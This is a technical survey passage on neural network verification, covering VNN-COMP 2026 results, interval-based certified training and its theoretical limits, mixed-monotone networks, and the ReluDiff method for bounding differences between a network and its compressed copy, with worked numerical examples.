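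*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for thirteen tools. The main track had 3,373 problems in 24 benchmarks, for a maximum score of 2,400. The table lists the top four tools and two simpler ones.

| Tool | Place | Score | Properties proved | Main method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | linear bounds with optimised slopes, branch and bound |
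| Vibecheck | 2 | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | linear bounds, zonotopes and exact solvers, branch and bound |
| PyRAT | 3 | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | zonotopes, branch and bound |
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | approximate bounds combined with logical deduction |
| SuperSimple | 9 | 665.3 | 544 | linear bounds without splitting |
| Agate | 13 | 0 | 254 | plain intervals with input splitting |

α,β-CROWN also won in 2025, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. That was the year it adopted Clip-and-Verify. Its name refers to the slopes α and to multipliers β that bring the conditions from neuron splits into the bounds. Vibecheck is new. Its two developers at Stony Brook University produced it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. PyRAT splits inputs on small networks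 and neurons on larger ReLU networks.

In 2026, α,β-CROWN solved 94% of the main track's problems, counting both proofs and counterexamples. This percentage slightly overstates its performance, because 1,080 of the problems came from one benchmark of small text classifiers with a single hidden layer. The scoring corrects for this by giving each benchmark equal weight, and α,β-CROWN still came close to the maximum score.

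SuperSimple is a deliberately simple baseline that searches for counterexamples and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN once each. It proved about a quarter as many properties as α,β-CROWN, which gives some idea of how much linear bounds can prove without branch and bound. Part of the gap comes from hardware, since SuperSimple ran without a GPU.

Agate's score is weaker evidence about plain intervals than it appears. Ladner and colleagues count 955 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and Agate's developer attributes invalid counterexamples to a late bug in the code that prepared them. The 254 proofs are better evidence, and they show that intervals with enough splitting can settle some competition problems, although Agate was an early version that didn't support every kind of network.

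Even the winner, α,β-CROWN, often runs out of time on harder problems. One of the 2026 benchmarks comes from a test that ran it on six image classifiers, using 10,000 images for each and allowing up to 1,000 seconds per image. It reached no answer for 2,994 of the 60,000 images. On the worst network, it ran out of time on 14% of the images, although the developers had trained all six networks to make such proofs easier.

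## Training networks to suit intervals, and what theorems rule out, 2018 to 2026

Certified training changes the network's weights until plain intervals are tight enough to prove robustness, instead of replacing the arithmetic as the methods in the previous section do.

For example, suppose a network computes ax − bx for x in [−1, 1]. Its output depends only on a − b, but its IBP radius is |a| + |b|. The network computes 0.1x both when a = 2.1 and b = 2 and when a = 0.1 and b = 0, but the radius is 4.1 in the first case and 0.1 in the second. Gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that lowers a penalty fastest. If the penalty is |a| + |b|, it lowers both weights at the same rate, so a − b stays at 0.1 as the weights move from (2.1, 2) to (0.1, 0). The same change also makes the interval exact for ReLU(ax) − ReLU(bx), which becomes ReLU(0.1x)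 − ReLU(0) and has the interval [0, 0.1].

At (0.1, 0), no overestimation remains. Training can then reduce the radius further only by flattening the function itself, which makes the network less accurate.

### Training on the worst case

Training minimises a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network is. For a classifier with scores z and correct class y, the usual loss is the cross-entropy,

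ln(1 + Σ exp(zⱼ − z_y)),

where the sum runs over the other classes j. It is close to 0 when the correct class is far ahead.

IBP training adds a second copy of this loss, computed from the worst scores that the intervals allow. The correct class gets its lower bound and every other class its upper bound. Suppose the correct class scores 2, with interval [1, 3], and the only other class scores 1, with interval [0, 2]. The ordinary loss is ln(1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.31, and the worst-case loss is ln(1 + e) ≈ 1.31. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, in *Scalable Verified Training for Provably Robust Image Classification*, the 2019 version of their IBP paper, minimise

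κ · ordinary loss + (1 − κ) · worst-case loss.

Gradient descent can work through the bounds because they consist only of sums, products with weights and maxima.

Gowal and colleagues found that training directly on this loss was unstable, so they started with an input radius of 0, where the two losses are equal, and slowly raised it to the target. They also lowered κ from 1 to ½ during training. Training with a final radius larger than the test radius sometimes gives more robust networks. DiffAI had trained networks on interval and zonotope bounds earlier in 2018, with a different loss.

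The table gives verified error rates, the percentage of test images for which a verifier could not prove that the network classifies the whole box correctly. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes. Pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1.

| Images | Radius | Previous best | IBP training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 3.67% | 2.23% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 19.32% | 8.05% |
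| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 78.22% | 67.96% |

Gowal and colleagues computed their rates with an exact solver, gave it up to ten minutes per image, and counted undecided images as errors. They also trained a network on ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. Its verified error at radius 1/255 was 93.87%, compared with 99.9% for random guessing among the thousand classes.

Ordinary accuracy fell sharply. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) cites an ordinary accuracy of 49.49% for the CIFAR-10 result, when networks without guarantees exceeded 95%.

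### Removing the last subtraction

A robustness proof needs a positive lower bound on every margin. Gowal and colleagues tighten these bounds by merging score subtraction into the last affine layer.

Let hₖ be the outputs of the last hidden layer, with radii rₖ, and let w_yk and w_jk be the weights from hₖ to the scores of classes y and j. The affine rule gives the two scores the radii Σ|w_yk|rₖ and Σ|w_jk|rₖ. Interval subtraction adds them, so the margin's radius is

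Σ(|w_yk| + |w_jk|)rₖ.

But both scores are sums over the same hidden values, so the margin is itself an affine function of them:

z_y − zⱼ = Σ(w_yk − w_jk)hₖ + (b_y − bⱼ).

Applying the affine rule once to this expression gives the radius

Σ|w_yk − w_jk|rₖ.

Both calculations give the same centre. Wherever the two weights have the same sign, merging reduces the radius by twice the smaller of their absolute values times rₖ.

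Suppose h₁ lies in [2, 4] and h₂ in [0, 1], so the radii are 1 and ½. The correct class scores 3h₁ + h₂ and the other class 2h₁ + 2h₂.

| Quantity | Interval | Radius |
|---|---|---|
| Correct class, 3h₁ + h₂ | [6, 13] | 3.5 |
| Other class, 2h₁ + 2h₂ | [4, 10] | 3 |
| Margin by subtracting intervals | [−4, 9] | 6.5 |
| Margin after merging, h₁ − h₂ | [1, 4] | 1.5 |

Only the merged bound proves that the correct class has the highest score. Cross-entropy depends only on differences between scores, so the merged bounds can also be used directly in the training loss.

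The merged margin is still a difference, h₁ − h₂, and the calculation treats h₁ and h₂ as independent. If they were ReLU(2.1x) and ReLU(2x) with x in [−1, 1], merging would leave the weights 1 and −1 and give the same interval as before, [−2, 2.1]. To merge further back, the verifier would have to combine the weights before the two ReLUs, but ReLU(p) − ReLU(q) is generally not a function of p − q. For example, p − q is 1 both when p = 1 and q = 0 and when p = 0 and q = −1, but ReLU(p) − ReLU(q) is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. The verifier therefore can't merge past the last ReLU layer unless its ReLUs are stable.

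### Why looser bounds can train better

In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same MNIST network with different bounding methods and found that tighter bounds generally gave worse results, even though they exaggerate the worst case less. The tightness column measures how well each method certifies an ordinarily trained network, summed over a range of radii. The last column gives the percentage of images certified at radius 0.3 after certified training.

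| Bounds used in training | Tightness | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| Plain intervals | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| Symbolic intervals | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| Plain intervals, with CROWN from the last layer | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| Zonotopes (DeepZ) | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

Symbolic intervals are provably tighter than plain ones, so with the same weights they certify every image that plain intervals certify, and perhaps more. This holds for the weights with which plain intervals certify the most images, so a perfect training procedure would certify at least as many images with symbolic intervals. If training with them certifies fewer, the cause must be gradient descent rather than the bounds, because good weights exist and it fails to find them.

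Jovanović and colleagues identify two obstacles. One is that some bounds jump when a weight changes slightly. An example is ReLU(x + b) − x for x in [−1, 1], with b trainable. If b is between 0 and 1, the ReLU is unstable, so symbolic intervals replace it with [0, 1 + b] and get [−1, 2 + b] for the difference. This approaches [−1, 3] as b approaches 1. At b = 1 the ReLU becomes stable, the two x terms cancel, and the interval shrinks to the single number 1. But below b = 1 the upper bound, 2 + b, falls as b falls, so gradient descent moves b away from 1. Plain intervals still give [−1, 3] at b = 1, so their bound is loose but does not jump.

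CROWN's bounds also jump, because its usual rule switches the slope of a ReLU's lower line between 0 and 1. Jovanović and colleagues call the other obstacle sensitivity. A sensitive method's loss bends so sharply as the weights change that the gradient poorly predicts the effect of a step. They identify sensitivity as the obstacle for zonotopes, whose lines move without jumps.

Attempts to modify the tighter methods often improved one property but damaged another, which also makes it hard to measure how much each contributes. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) accepts the earlier diagnosis and proposes smoothing the loss so that training can use tighter bounds.

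### How training tightens the intervals

Mao and colleagues measure tightness differently, as the exact radius divided by the IBP radius, so a ratio of 1 means IBP is exact. They prove that IBP training raises this ratio in networks without ReLUs. In experiments on ReLU networks, IBP training raised the ratio almost to 1, while methods that don't use IBP hardly changed it. Networks trained without IBP were more accurate on ordinary images but less robust.

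Their analysis of two-layer networks without ReLUs suggests why tightness reduces accuracy. IBP is exact only if all paths from a given input to a given output have weight products of the same sign. Suppose no weight is zero. Two inputs and two outputs are connected through any one hidden neuron by four paths, and each path's sign is the product of its two weights' signs. Multiplying the four path signs together counts each weight's sign twice, so the result is positive. If IBP is exact, each path has the same sign as its input's overall effect on its output, so an even number of the four effects are negative.

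This is a severe restriction. If the first output rises with both x₁ and x₂, and the second output rises with x₁, the second output must also rise with x₂. In a network with d inputs and d outputs, we can choose the signs in one row and one column of the overall matrix, and these determine the rest. For d = 100, we can choose only 199 of the 10,000 signs. Weights of zero relax the condition, but they also remove connections.

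Later methods showed that training does not need near-perfectly tight bounds. Many apply IBP in training to only part of the input box, such as a small box around an input found by an attack. Others mix the IBP loss with the loss at attacked inputs. These training bounds are unsound because they may miss the worst case, but the final guarantee is unaffected because a sound verifier checks the finished network. Mao and colleagues found that these methods tighten the bounds less than full IBP training but perform better. They also found that widening layers improved certified accuracy, while adding layers did not.

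Researchers still test such methods on small images. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) uses a seven-layer convolutional network and these settings:

| Images | Radii |
|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 and 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 and 8/255 |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 |

TinyImageNet has 200 classes of 64 × 64 pixel photographs. The paper reports certified accuracy alongside accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks. The true robust accuracy lies between the two, because a proof covers every input in the box, while an attack may miss one that the network misclassifies.

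For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the setting of Gowal and colleagues' best-known result, IBP methods no longer lead. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* says the unquestioned state of the art there is Lipschitz-based methods, which limit how fast the output can change with the input. It excludes that setting when comparing improvements from certified training of ReLU networks. Its own method trains a network to imitate a teacher trained only to resist attacks, and achieves gains similar to those of the best earlier advances, with extra computation in training or verification.

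Training can also penalise interval widths for purposes other than robustness. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (Tsay, 2026) trains networks to stand in for complicated functions inside optimisation problems. Penalties based on interval widths, unstable ReLUs and the gap left by a linear relaxation cut the exact solver's running time by up to four orders of magnitude, with competitive accuracy.

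### A suitable network exists for every continuous function

The low accuracies raised the question of whether intervals were too crude. Baader and colleagues proved in 2019 that intervals can, in principle, be precise enough. For any continuous function f on a closed, bounded region and any tolerance δ > 0, there is a ReLU network whose IBP intervals closely match the ranges of f on every box in the region. If the exact range of f on a box is [l, u], the network's interval contains [l + δ, u − δ] and lies inside [l − δ, u + δ].

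A single network has this property for all boxes at once. For a box that contains only one point, the condition reduces to the classical theorem that networks can approximate any continuous function. The classical theorem alone is not enough, because two networks that compute the same function can produce different output intervals. Baader and colleagues give the example of a function that is 1 for x below 0, 1 − x for x between 0 and 1, and 0 for x above 1. On [0, 1], one of their networks for this function produces the interval [0, 1.5], and another produces the exact range, [0, 1]. The formula ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)) also gives the exact range, since x occurs in it only once.

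Their construction cuts the graph of f into horizontal slices of height δ/2 and builds a separate subnetwork for each. Every subnetwork clips its output, so interval arithmetic can't overestimate a slice by more than the slice's height. For any box, at most two slices add error to the lower bound and at most two add error to the upper bound, so the error at each end is at most δ.

*Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues, 2020) extends the theorem to any activation function from which one can build a non-decreasing function that levels off on both sides. ReLU qualifies because ReLU(1 − ReLU(−x)) rises from 0 to 1 and stays there. Sigmoid, tanh and most other activations in use also qualify.

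These constructions grow exponentially with the size of the input domain. Wang and colleagues prove that no efficient construction exists, under a standard assumption in complexity theory. A fast way to turn any network into an equivalent one with tight intervals would also give a fast estimate of the original network's range, using a single IBP pass. But for networks with outputs in [0, 1], estimating the range to within any tolerance below ½ is harder than any NP-complete problem. (A tolerance of ½ is trivial, since one can always answer ½.) A network that suits intervals may therefore exist but be too large to use or too hard to find.

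### What intervals cannot prove for any network

Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, found a classification task with three points on a line that defeats every ReLU network. The points −2 and 2 belong to the negative class and 0 to the positive class. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so a perfect classifier would be robust at every radius below 1. Such classifiers exist, and one hidden layer is enough:

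1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = 1 − |x|

This function is positive between −1 and 1 and negative outside that interval. On [−ε, ε], IBP gives [1 − 2ε, 1] because its bounds allow both ReLUs to output ε at once, so IBP proves the positive class only for ε below ½.

A different network does better:

1 − 10·ReLU(x − 0.9) − 10·ReLU(−x − 0.9)

Up to radius 0.9, both ReLUs are off and the interval is exact. Beyond 0.9, the lower bound is 1 − 20(ε − 0.9), which is positive for ε below 0.95. Replacing 0.9 with 0.99 and 10 with 100 raises the limit to 0.995. Similar changes can bring the limit as close to 1 as we like, but Mirman and colleagues prove that no ReLU network, of any size or shape, allows IBP to prove all three points robust at every radius below 1.

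Suppose a network f succeeded. It would be negative just outside −1 and 1 and positive just inside, so by continuity f(−1) = f(1) = 0. By their main theorem in one dimension, if a ReLU network takes the same value at two points, there is an interval [a, b] strictly between them whose IBP bounds include that value. Some [a, b] inside (−1, 1) therefore has IBP bounds that include 0. Let ε be the larger of |a| and |b|, which is less than 1. Widening the input to [−ε, ε] cannot narrow the bounds, so they still include 0 and the IBP proof fails at radius ε.

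The theorem forces a loss of precision only if the function leaves a value and later returns to it, as 1 − |x| does. In *The Fundamental Limits of Neural Networks for Interval Certified Robustness*, Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2022) summarise it more broadly, saying that intervals can't be precise everywhere for non-invertible functions. Taken literally, this is too broad, because ReLU maps every negative number to 0 and so is not invertible, yet its interval rule is exact. The theorem also depends on the activation. If |x| is used as an activation with an exact interval rule, IBP gives [1 − ε, 1] for 1 − |x| and proves every radius below 1. Mirman and colleagues acknowledge this exception, but in preliminary experiments such activations made neither training nor proofs easier.

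For networks with one hidden layer, they prove a limit that holds even at a fixed radius. The k data points lie at 2, 4, 6 and so on, with labels alternating between −1 and 1, and the network must output exactly the label at each point. For any radius α with 0 < α ≤ 1, IBP can't prove the network robust at radius α around every point once k reaches 2/α + 5, rounded up, which is 9 points for α = ½ and 25 for α = 0.1.

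A one-layer network can produce a zigzag function by switching on a ReLU with coefficient −2 at each peak and one with coefficient 2 at each trough. Those ReLUs stay on for all larger x. Their slopes cancel in the true function, but IBP adds their absolute values, so after m turns the radius of the output interval is roughly 2mα. Once this radius exceeds 1, the interval contains both positive and negative values.

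These limits don't contradict the approximation theorem, in which the tolerance δ is chosen first and the network may depend on it. To prove the point 0 robust at radius ε, the approximated function must stay above δ on [−ε, ε]. Any continuous classifier for the three points falls to 0 at ±1, so for a fixed δ the proof fails when ε is close enough to 1. A smaller δ allows proofs at radii closer to 1 but requires another network, as in the example with 0.9 and 0.99. The one-layer limit doesn't contradict the theorem either, because the approximating networks have more layers. Mirman and colleagues note that two hidden layers are enough.

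They suggest that their results explain why certified accuracy is so far below ordinary accuracy. In 2021 they put the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 60.5%, for the smaller radius of 2/255, compared with over 95% ordinary accuracy. The explanation is doubtful because benchmarks use a fixed radius and deep networks, and if a continuous classifier is robust at that radius with some margin to spare, the approximation theorem guarantees a network for which IBP can prove that robustness. The size of that network and the difficulty of finding it are more likely causes.

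### Networks with nothing to subtract

IBP is exact for a network with no negative weights and a non-decreasing activation such as ReLU. The bounds are the network's outputs at the lower and upper corners of the box. But the output of such a network can never fall when an input rises, so it cannot represent most useful functions.

In October 2026, Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff (2026), in *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation*, reported experiments with networks that subtract only once. Their network computes Φ₊(x) − Φ₋(x), where Φ₊ and Φ₋ are both non-decreasing networks. For inputs between a lower corner a and an upper corner b, the output lies in

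[Φ₊(a) − Φ₋(b), Φ₊(b) − Φ₋(a)].

This is ordinary interval subtraction applied to two exact ranges, so all the overestimation comes from the subtraction. The amount depends on how the network splits the function between the two parts. For the function 0.1x on [−1, 1], Φ₊ = 2.1x and Φ₋ = 2x give [−4.1, 4.1], while Φ₊ = 0.1x and Φ₋ = 0 give the exact range, [−0.1, 0.1].

No division can make the interval narrower than the function's total variation, the sum of all its rises and falls as the inputs increase. Each rise of the function requires Φ₊ to rise at least as much, and each fall requires the same of Φ₋. Fingerhut and colleagues' example is 1 − |x − 1| on [0, 2], which rises by 1 and then falls by 1, so its total variation is 2. Its exact range is [0, 1], but the best division gives [−1, 1] and another gives [−2, 2]. For 2.1x − 2x, which only rises, the total variation equals the exact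 width of 0.2.

The networks are trained to predict numerical values, with β times the interval's width added to the loss. The table gives the results for a one-input function and for a model of liquid in connected tanks. R² measures accuracy and equals 1 for perfect predictions. The ratio is the interval's width divided by the width of the range found by sampling.

| β | One input: R² | Ratio | Tanks: R² | Ratio |
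|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.985 | 1.821 | 1.000 | 1.883 |
| 0.01 | 0.986 | 1.024 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 0.05 | 0.988 | 1.004 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| 0.2 | 0.980 | 1.000 | 0.985 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.939 | 1.000 | 0.865 | 1.000 |

A small penalty removes nearly all the overestimation while barely reducing accuracy. Increasing the penalty further can only flatten the function, as in the example of ax − bx.

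On eight-layer networks of this kind, the intervals were on average 5% wider than the sampled range, compared with 26% for CROWN, 44% for zonotopes and 0.2% for α-CROWN. Computing them took 0.21 milliseconds, while α-CROWN took 4,330 milliseconds. IBP necessarily gives identical bounds on these networks, but the implementation used for comparison was about 11 times slower than two plain forward passes.

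The new networks did much worse when they were shallow. With two layers, their intervals were 5.9 times as wide as the sampled range, while zonotopes on ordinary networks trained on the same task were 1.08 times as wide. The new networks overtook the zonotopes at six layers. Fingerhut and colleagues tested only regression tasks, so the experiments don't show whether the new networks could classify images as accurately as IBP-trained networks.

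## Bounding the difference of two networks directly, 2020

All the methods so far bound the values inside a single network. To compare two networks, a verifier can bound each one and subtract, or merge them into one larger network that performs the subtraction at the end. ReluDiff, a tool from the 2020 paper that supplied the example of 2.1x and 2x, instead matches each neuron in one network with its counterpart in the other and propagates a bound on their difference through the layers, so it needs no final subtraction.

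Paulsen and colleagues consider a network f and a second network f′ with the same layers but different weights. They aim to prove that the two are ε-equivalent on a given input box, meaning that |f′(x) − f(x)| < ε for every x in the box. The second network is usually a compressed copy of the first, for example with rounded weights. It can also be a pruned copy, because deleting a connection is the same as setting its weight to 0.

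ReluDiff subtracts the original from the copy, reversing the order used earlier in this report. The running example becomes 2x − 2.1x = −0.1x, whose exact range on [−1, 1] is still [−0.1, 0.1]. With ReLUs, the difference is ReLU(2x) − ReLU(2.1x) = −0.1·ReLU(x), whose exact range is [−0.1, 0].

### Subtracting a network from itself

Paulsen and colleagues first tried existing verifiers on the easiest case, in which f′ is identical to f. They merged two copies of the network into one that computes f(x) − f(x), and tried to prove that its output stays within ε of 0. ReluVal, which uses symbolic intervals, timed out after several hours. DeepPoly, which uses linear bounds, could not prove it, and more time would not have helped because the method is incomplete. ReluDiff proved it for any ε in less than a second.

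The merged network encodes the fact that both copies receive the same input, but ReluVal loses that information at unstable ReLUs, as described earlier. For x in [−1, 1], it replaces ReLU(2.1x) with [0, 2.1] in both copies, so the difference becomes [−2.1, 2.1]. Teuber and colleagues later also attributed the inefficiency of merged networks to approximation errors accumulating separately in the two halves.

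The main example in the ReluDiff paper is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of two neurons and one output, and a copy with all weights rounded to whole numbers. The inputs are x₁ in [4, 6] and x₂ in [1, 5]. Three methods give these bounds:

| Method | Interval | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Bound each network, then subtract | [−25.76, 22.93] | 48.69 |
| Merge the networks, use symbolic intervals | [−21.36, 19.13] | 40.49 |
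| ReluDiff, first pass | [−0.53, 6.81] | 7.34 |

The first two intervals appear to be for f − f′ and the third for f′ − f, so only the widths can be compared directly.

The symbolic bounds for the two networks show why merging helps so little:

- f lies between −1.2x₁ − 1.1x₂ and −1.1x₁ − x₂ + 19.53
- f′ lies between −x₁ − x₂ and −x₁ − x₂ + 20

The constants 19.53 and 20 come from concretising an unstable neuron. They are nearly equal, but they do not cancel, because subtraction combines the upper bound of one network with the lower bound of the other, and neither lower bound contains such a constant.

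### Differences through an affine layer

Suppose a neuron has the value n in f and n′ in f′, and let d = n′ − n. The next layer multiplies n by the weight w in f, and n′ by w′ in f′. Adding and subtracting w′n gives

w′n′ − wn = w′n′ − w′n + w′n − wn = w′d + (w′ − w)n.

The first term passes on the difference from the previous layer, and the second adds the difference created by the changed weight. ReluDiff computes both terms for every connection into a neuron and sums the results. If the networks have biases, it also adds the difference between their biases.

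At the input, d is 0 because both networks receive the same x. For 2.1x and 2x on [−1, 1], the rule therefore gives

2·[0, 0] + (2 − 2.1)·[−1, 1] = [−0.1, 0.1],

which is exact. The interval for x is now multiplied by the change in the weight, 0.1. Interval subtraction in effect multiplies it by the sum of the two weights, 4.1.

Unlike interval subtraction, the rule also distinguishes 2x from the faulty copy −2x. For −2x, the weight change is −4.1 and the bound is [−4.1, 4.1].

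The first hidden layer of the example network computes 1.9x₁ − 2.1x₂ and 1.1x₁ + x₂, and the rounded copy computes 2x₁ − 2x₂ and x₁ + x₂. Before the ReLUs, the differences are

- first pair: 0.1x₁ + 0.1x₂, in [0.5, 1.1]
- second pair: −0.1x₁, in [−0.6, −0.4]

In later layers, the dependency problem can return, because d and n both depend on the input. Suppose f multiplies x by 2.1 and then by 1.9, while f′ multiplies it by 2 twice. The true difference is 4x − 3.99x = 0.01x. After the first layer, d = −0.1x lies in [−0.1, 0.1] and n = 2.1x in [−2.1, 2.1]. With plain intervals, the second layer gives

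2·[−0.1, 0.1] + 0.1·[−2.1, 2.1] = [−0.41, 0.41],

which is 41 times too wide. The two rounding errors nearly cancel, but plain intervals add their sizes. (Bounding the networks separately and subtracting gives [−7.99, 7.99].) ReluDiff avoids this by writing its bounds on d and n as expressions in the inputs whenever it can. Here it computes 2·(−0.1x) + 0.1·(2.1x) = 0.01x, which is exact.

### Differences through a ReLU

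A single ReLU can be always on, always off or unstable, so a pair has nine possible combinations. To handle these, ReluDiff also keeps a bound on the value of each neuron in each network, and therefore tracks n, n′ and d for every pair.

The table gives the difference between the two outputs, ReLU(n′) − ReLU(n).

| | f′ off | f′ on | f′ unstable |
|---|---|---|---|
| **f off** | 0 | n′ | from 0 to the largest n′ |
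| **f on** | −n | d | max(−n, d) |
| **f unstable** | from minus the largest n to 0 | min(n′, d) | see below |

If both neurons are stable, ReluDiff can keep the result as an expression in the inputs. For a faithful copy, the most common of these cases is probably that both neurons are on, and the difference d then passes through unchanged.

If one neuron is off, its output is 0 and only the other neuron matters. The remaining three cases are harder, and a straightforward approach would subtract the intervals of the two outputs. ReluDiff instead replaces n′ with n + d and bounds

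ReLU(n + d) − ReLU(n).

This uses the fact that the two inputs can't be further apart than d allows. For example, suppose the neuron in f is on and the one in f′ is unstable. Then ReLU(n) = n, and there are two possibilities:

- If n + d ≥ 0, the difference is n + d − n = d. In this case d ≥ −n.
- If n + d < 0, the difference is 0 − n = −n. In this case d < −n.

In both cases the result is the larger of −n and d. Its lower bound is the larger of their lower bounds, and its upper bound is the larger of their upper bounds. If n lies in [1, 5] and d in [−2, 0.5], the result lies in [−2, 0.5]. Subtracting the output intervals would give [0, 5.5] − [1, 5] = [−5, 4.5]. The case with min(n′, d) works the same way with the two networks exchanged.

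When both neurons are unstable, a short argument about slopes gives the bound. A ReLU never falls when its input rises, and it never rises by more than its input does. Changing the input from n to n + d therefore changes the output by an amount between 0 and d:

- If d is never negative, the difference lies between 0 and the largest d.
- If d is never positive, it lies between the smallest d and 0.
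- If d can have either sign, it lies between the smallest and the largest d.

The difference also can't exceed the largest n′ or fall below minus the largest n, so a verifier can use whichever limit is tighter at each end.

In the example, the first pair of neurons is unstable in both networks, with values in [−2.9, 9.3] and [−2, 10] before the ReLUs. Their difference d lies in [0.5, 1.1] before the ReLUs, so it lies in [0, 1.1] after them, while interval subtraction would give [−9.3, 10]. The second pair is on in both networks, so its difference stays in [−0.6, −0.4], while interval subtraction would give [−6.6, 5.6].

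### The running example with ReLUs

For 2.1x and 2x with x in [−1, 1], both ReLUs are unstable and d = −0.1x can have either sign. The slope argument bounds the difference by [−0.1, 0.1]. The algorithm in the ReluDiff paper gives a looser bound, [−0.1, 2], because it takes its upper bound from the largest n′ without using the largest d. According to a footnote, the tighter bound is valid, but Paulsen and colleagues had not yet proved it when they submitted the paper. The proof is in the appendix.

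The earlier methods give the following results, with signs reversed to match ReluDiff's order.

| Method | Bound on ReLU(2x) − ReLU(2.1x) | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Interval subtraction | [−2.1, 2] | 4.1 |
| Zonotopes | [−1.1, 1.05] | 2.15 |
| ReluDiff, algorithm as printed | [−0.1, 2] | 2.1 |
| Linear bounds, best slopes | [−1.05, 1] | 2.05 |
| ReluDiff, tighter upper bound | [−0.1, 0.1] | 0.2 |
| Exact range | [−0.1, 0] | 0.1 |

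On this pair, the algorithm as printed gives a slightly wider interval than bounding each network separately with the best linear bounds, and it overestimates only at the upper end. With the tighter bound, the interval is twice as wide as the exact range.

The remaining overestimation comes from negative x. The value d = 0.1 occurs only at x = −1, where both ReLUs output 0, but ReluDiff has already replaced d with its range, which doesn't show where d is positive. Splitting the input at 0 removes the overestimation. On the negative half, both neurons output 0, so their difference is 0. On the positive half, d is never positive, so the difference lies in [−0.1, 0]. The union of the two results is [−0.1, 0], which is the exact range.

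The rules also explain why ReluDiff passes the test with two identical networks. Every weight change is 0, so d is 0 after the first affine layer. Each ReLU and each later affine layer then keeps d at 0, regardless of how many ReLUs are unstable or how large the input box is.

The method depends on pairing neurons that compute similar values. Reordering the hidden neurons of f′ and moving their weights accordingly would not change the function it computes, but ReluDiff would then compare unrelated neurons and could return a very wide bound. Rounding and pruning keep the neurons in their places, but nothing ensures that a network trained from scratch has similar neurons in the same positions.

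### Choosing which input to split

If the first pass does not prove the property, ReluDiff evaluates both networks at a fixed number of sample inputs. If their outputs differ by more than the tolerance at any of these, the property is false and the tool stops. Otherwise it halves the range of one input variable and analyses each half separately.

ReluVal chooses the input with the largest product of interval width and slope, as described earlier. This can be a poor choice for comparing two networks, because an input may strongly affect both outputs but hardly affect their difference. ReluDiff therefore uses the difference between the two networks' slopes.

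ReluDiff bounds the slope of each network's output with respect to each input by working backwards from the output. The forward pass has already recorded the state of each ReLU, whose slope is 1 if it is on, 0 if it is off and somewhere in [0, 1] if it is unstable. The backward pass multiplies these ReLU slopes by the weights, layer by layer, until it reaches the inputs. ReluDiff then subtracts one network's slope intervals from the other's and multiplies the largest possible slope difference for each input by the width of that input's range.

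Paulsen and colleagues give an example whose slopes match these two functions:

- f = ReLU(1.1x₁) − ReLU(0.5x₂)
- f′ = ReLU(1.2x₁) − ReLU(x₂)

Here x₁ lies in [0, 1.5] and x₂ in [−0.5, 0.5].

| | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Slope of f | 1.1 | [−0.5, 0] |
| Slope of f′ | 1.2 | [−1, 0] |
| Slope of f minus slope of f′ | −0.1 | [−0.5, 1] |
| ReluVal's measure for f | 1.65 | 0.5 |
| ReluDiff's measure | 0.15 | 1 |

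ReluVal's rule would split x₁, which gains nothing because the ReLUs of x₁ are already stable. ReluDiff splits x₂ at its midpoint, 0, which makes the remaining ReLUs stable.

The slope difference for x₂ comes from ordinary interval subtraction, [−0.5, 0] − [−1, 0] = [−0.5, 1], so it can overestimate too. This can lead ReluDiff to split the wrong input, but it can't make a proof wrong, because the slopes only determine the order of the splits.

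### What ReluDiff could prove

Paulsen and colleagues tested ReluDiff on 49 networks: the 45 ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks from the Reluplex experiments, three classifiers for MNIST digits, and one network that recognises activities such as walking or sitting from smartphone sensors (HAR). They compared each network with a copy whose weights they had cut from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. This changes a weight by about 0.1% at most, unless the weight is extremely small. By the formula in the worked example, interval subtraction gives a range about 2,000 times too wide when a single weight changes by 0.1%.

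The tolerance was 0.05 for ACAS Xu, whose scores lie between −0.5 and 0.5; 1 for MNIST, whose scores typically lie between −10 and 10; and 0.25 for HAR, whose scores lie between −20 and 20. Each problem had a 30-minute time limit. ReluVal and DeepPoly took the merged networks as input.

| Problems | Number | ReluDiff | ReluVal | DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 142 | 123 | 69 | 8 |
| MNIST, every pixel ±3 out of 255 | 300 | 222 | 47 | 34 |
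| MNIST, three pixels unrestricted | 300 | 300 | 297 | 280 |
| HAR, every input ±0.1 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 842 | 745 | 413 | 322 |

ReluDiff proved all 100 HAR problems in 29 seconds in total, while ReluVal used its full 50 hours and proved none. On the smallest MNIST network with every pixel varying, ReluDiff also took 29 seconds for 100 problems, while ReluVal took about 26.5 hours and proved 47.

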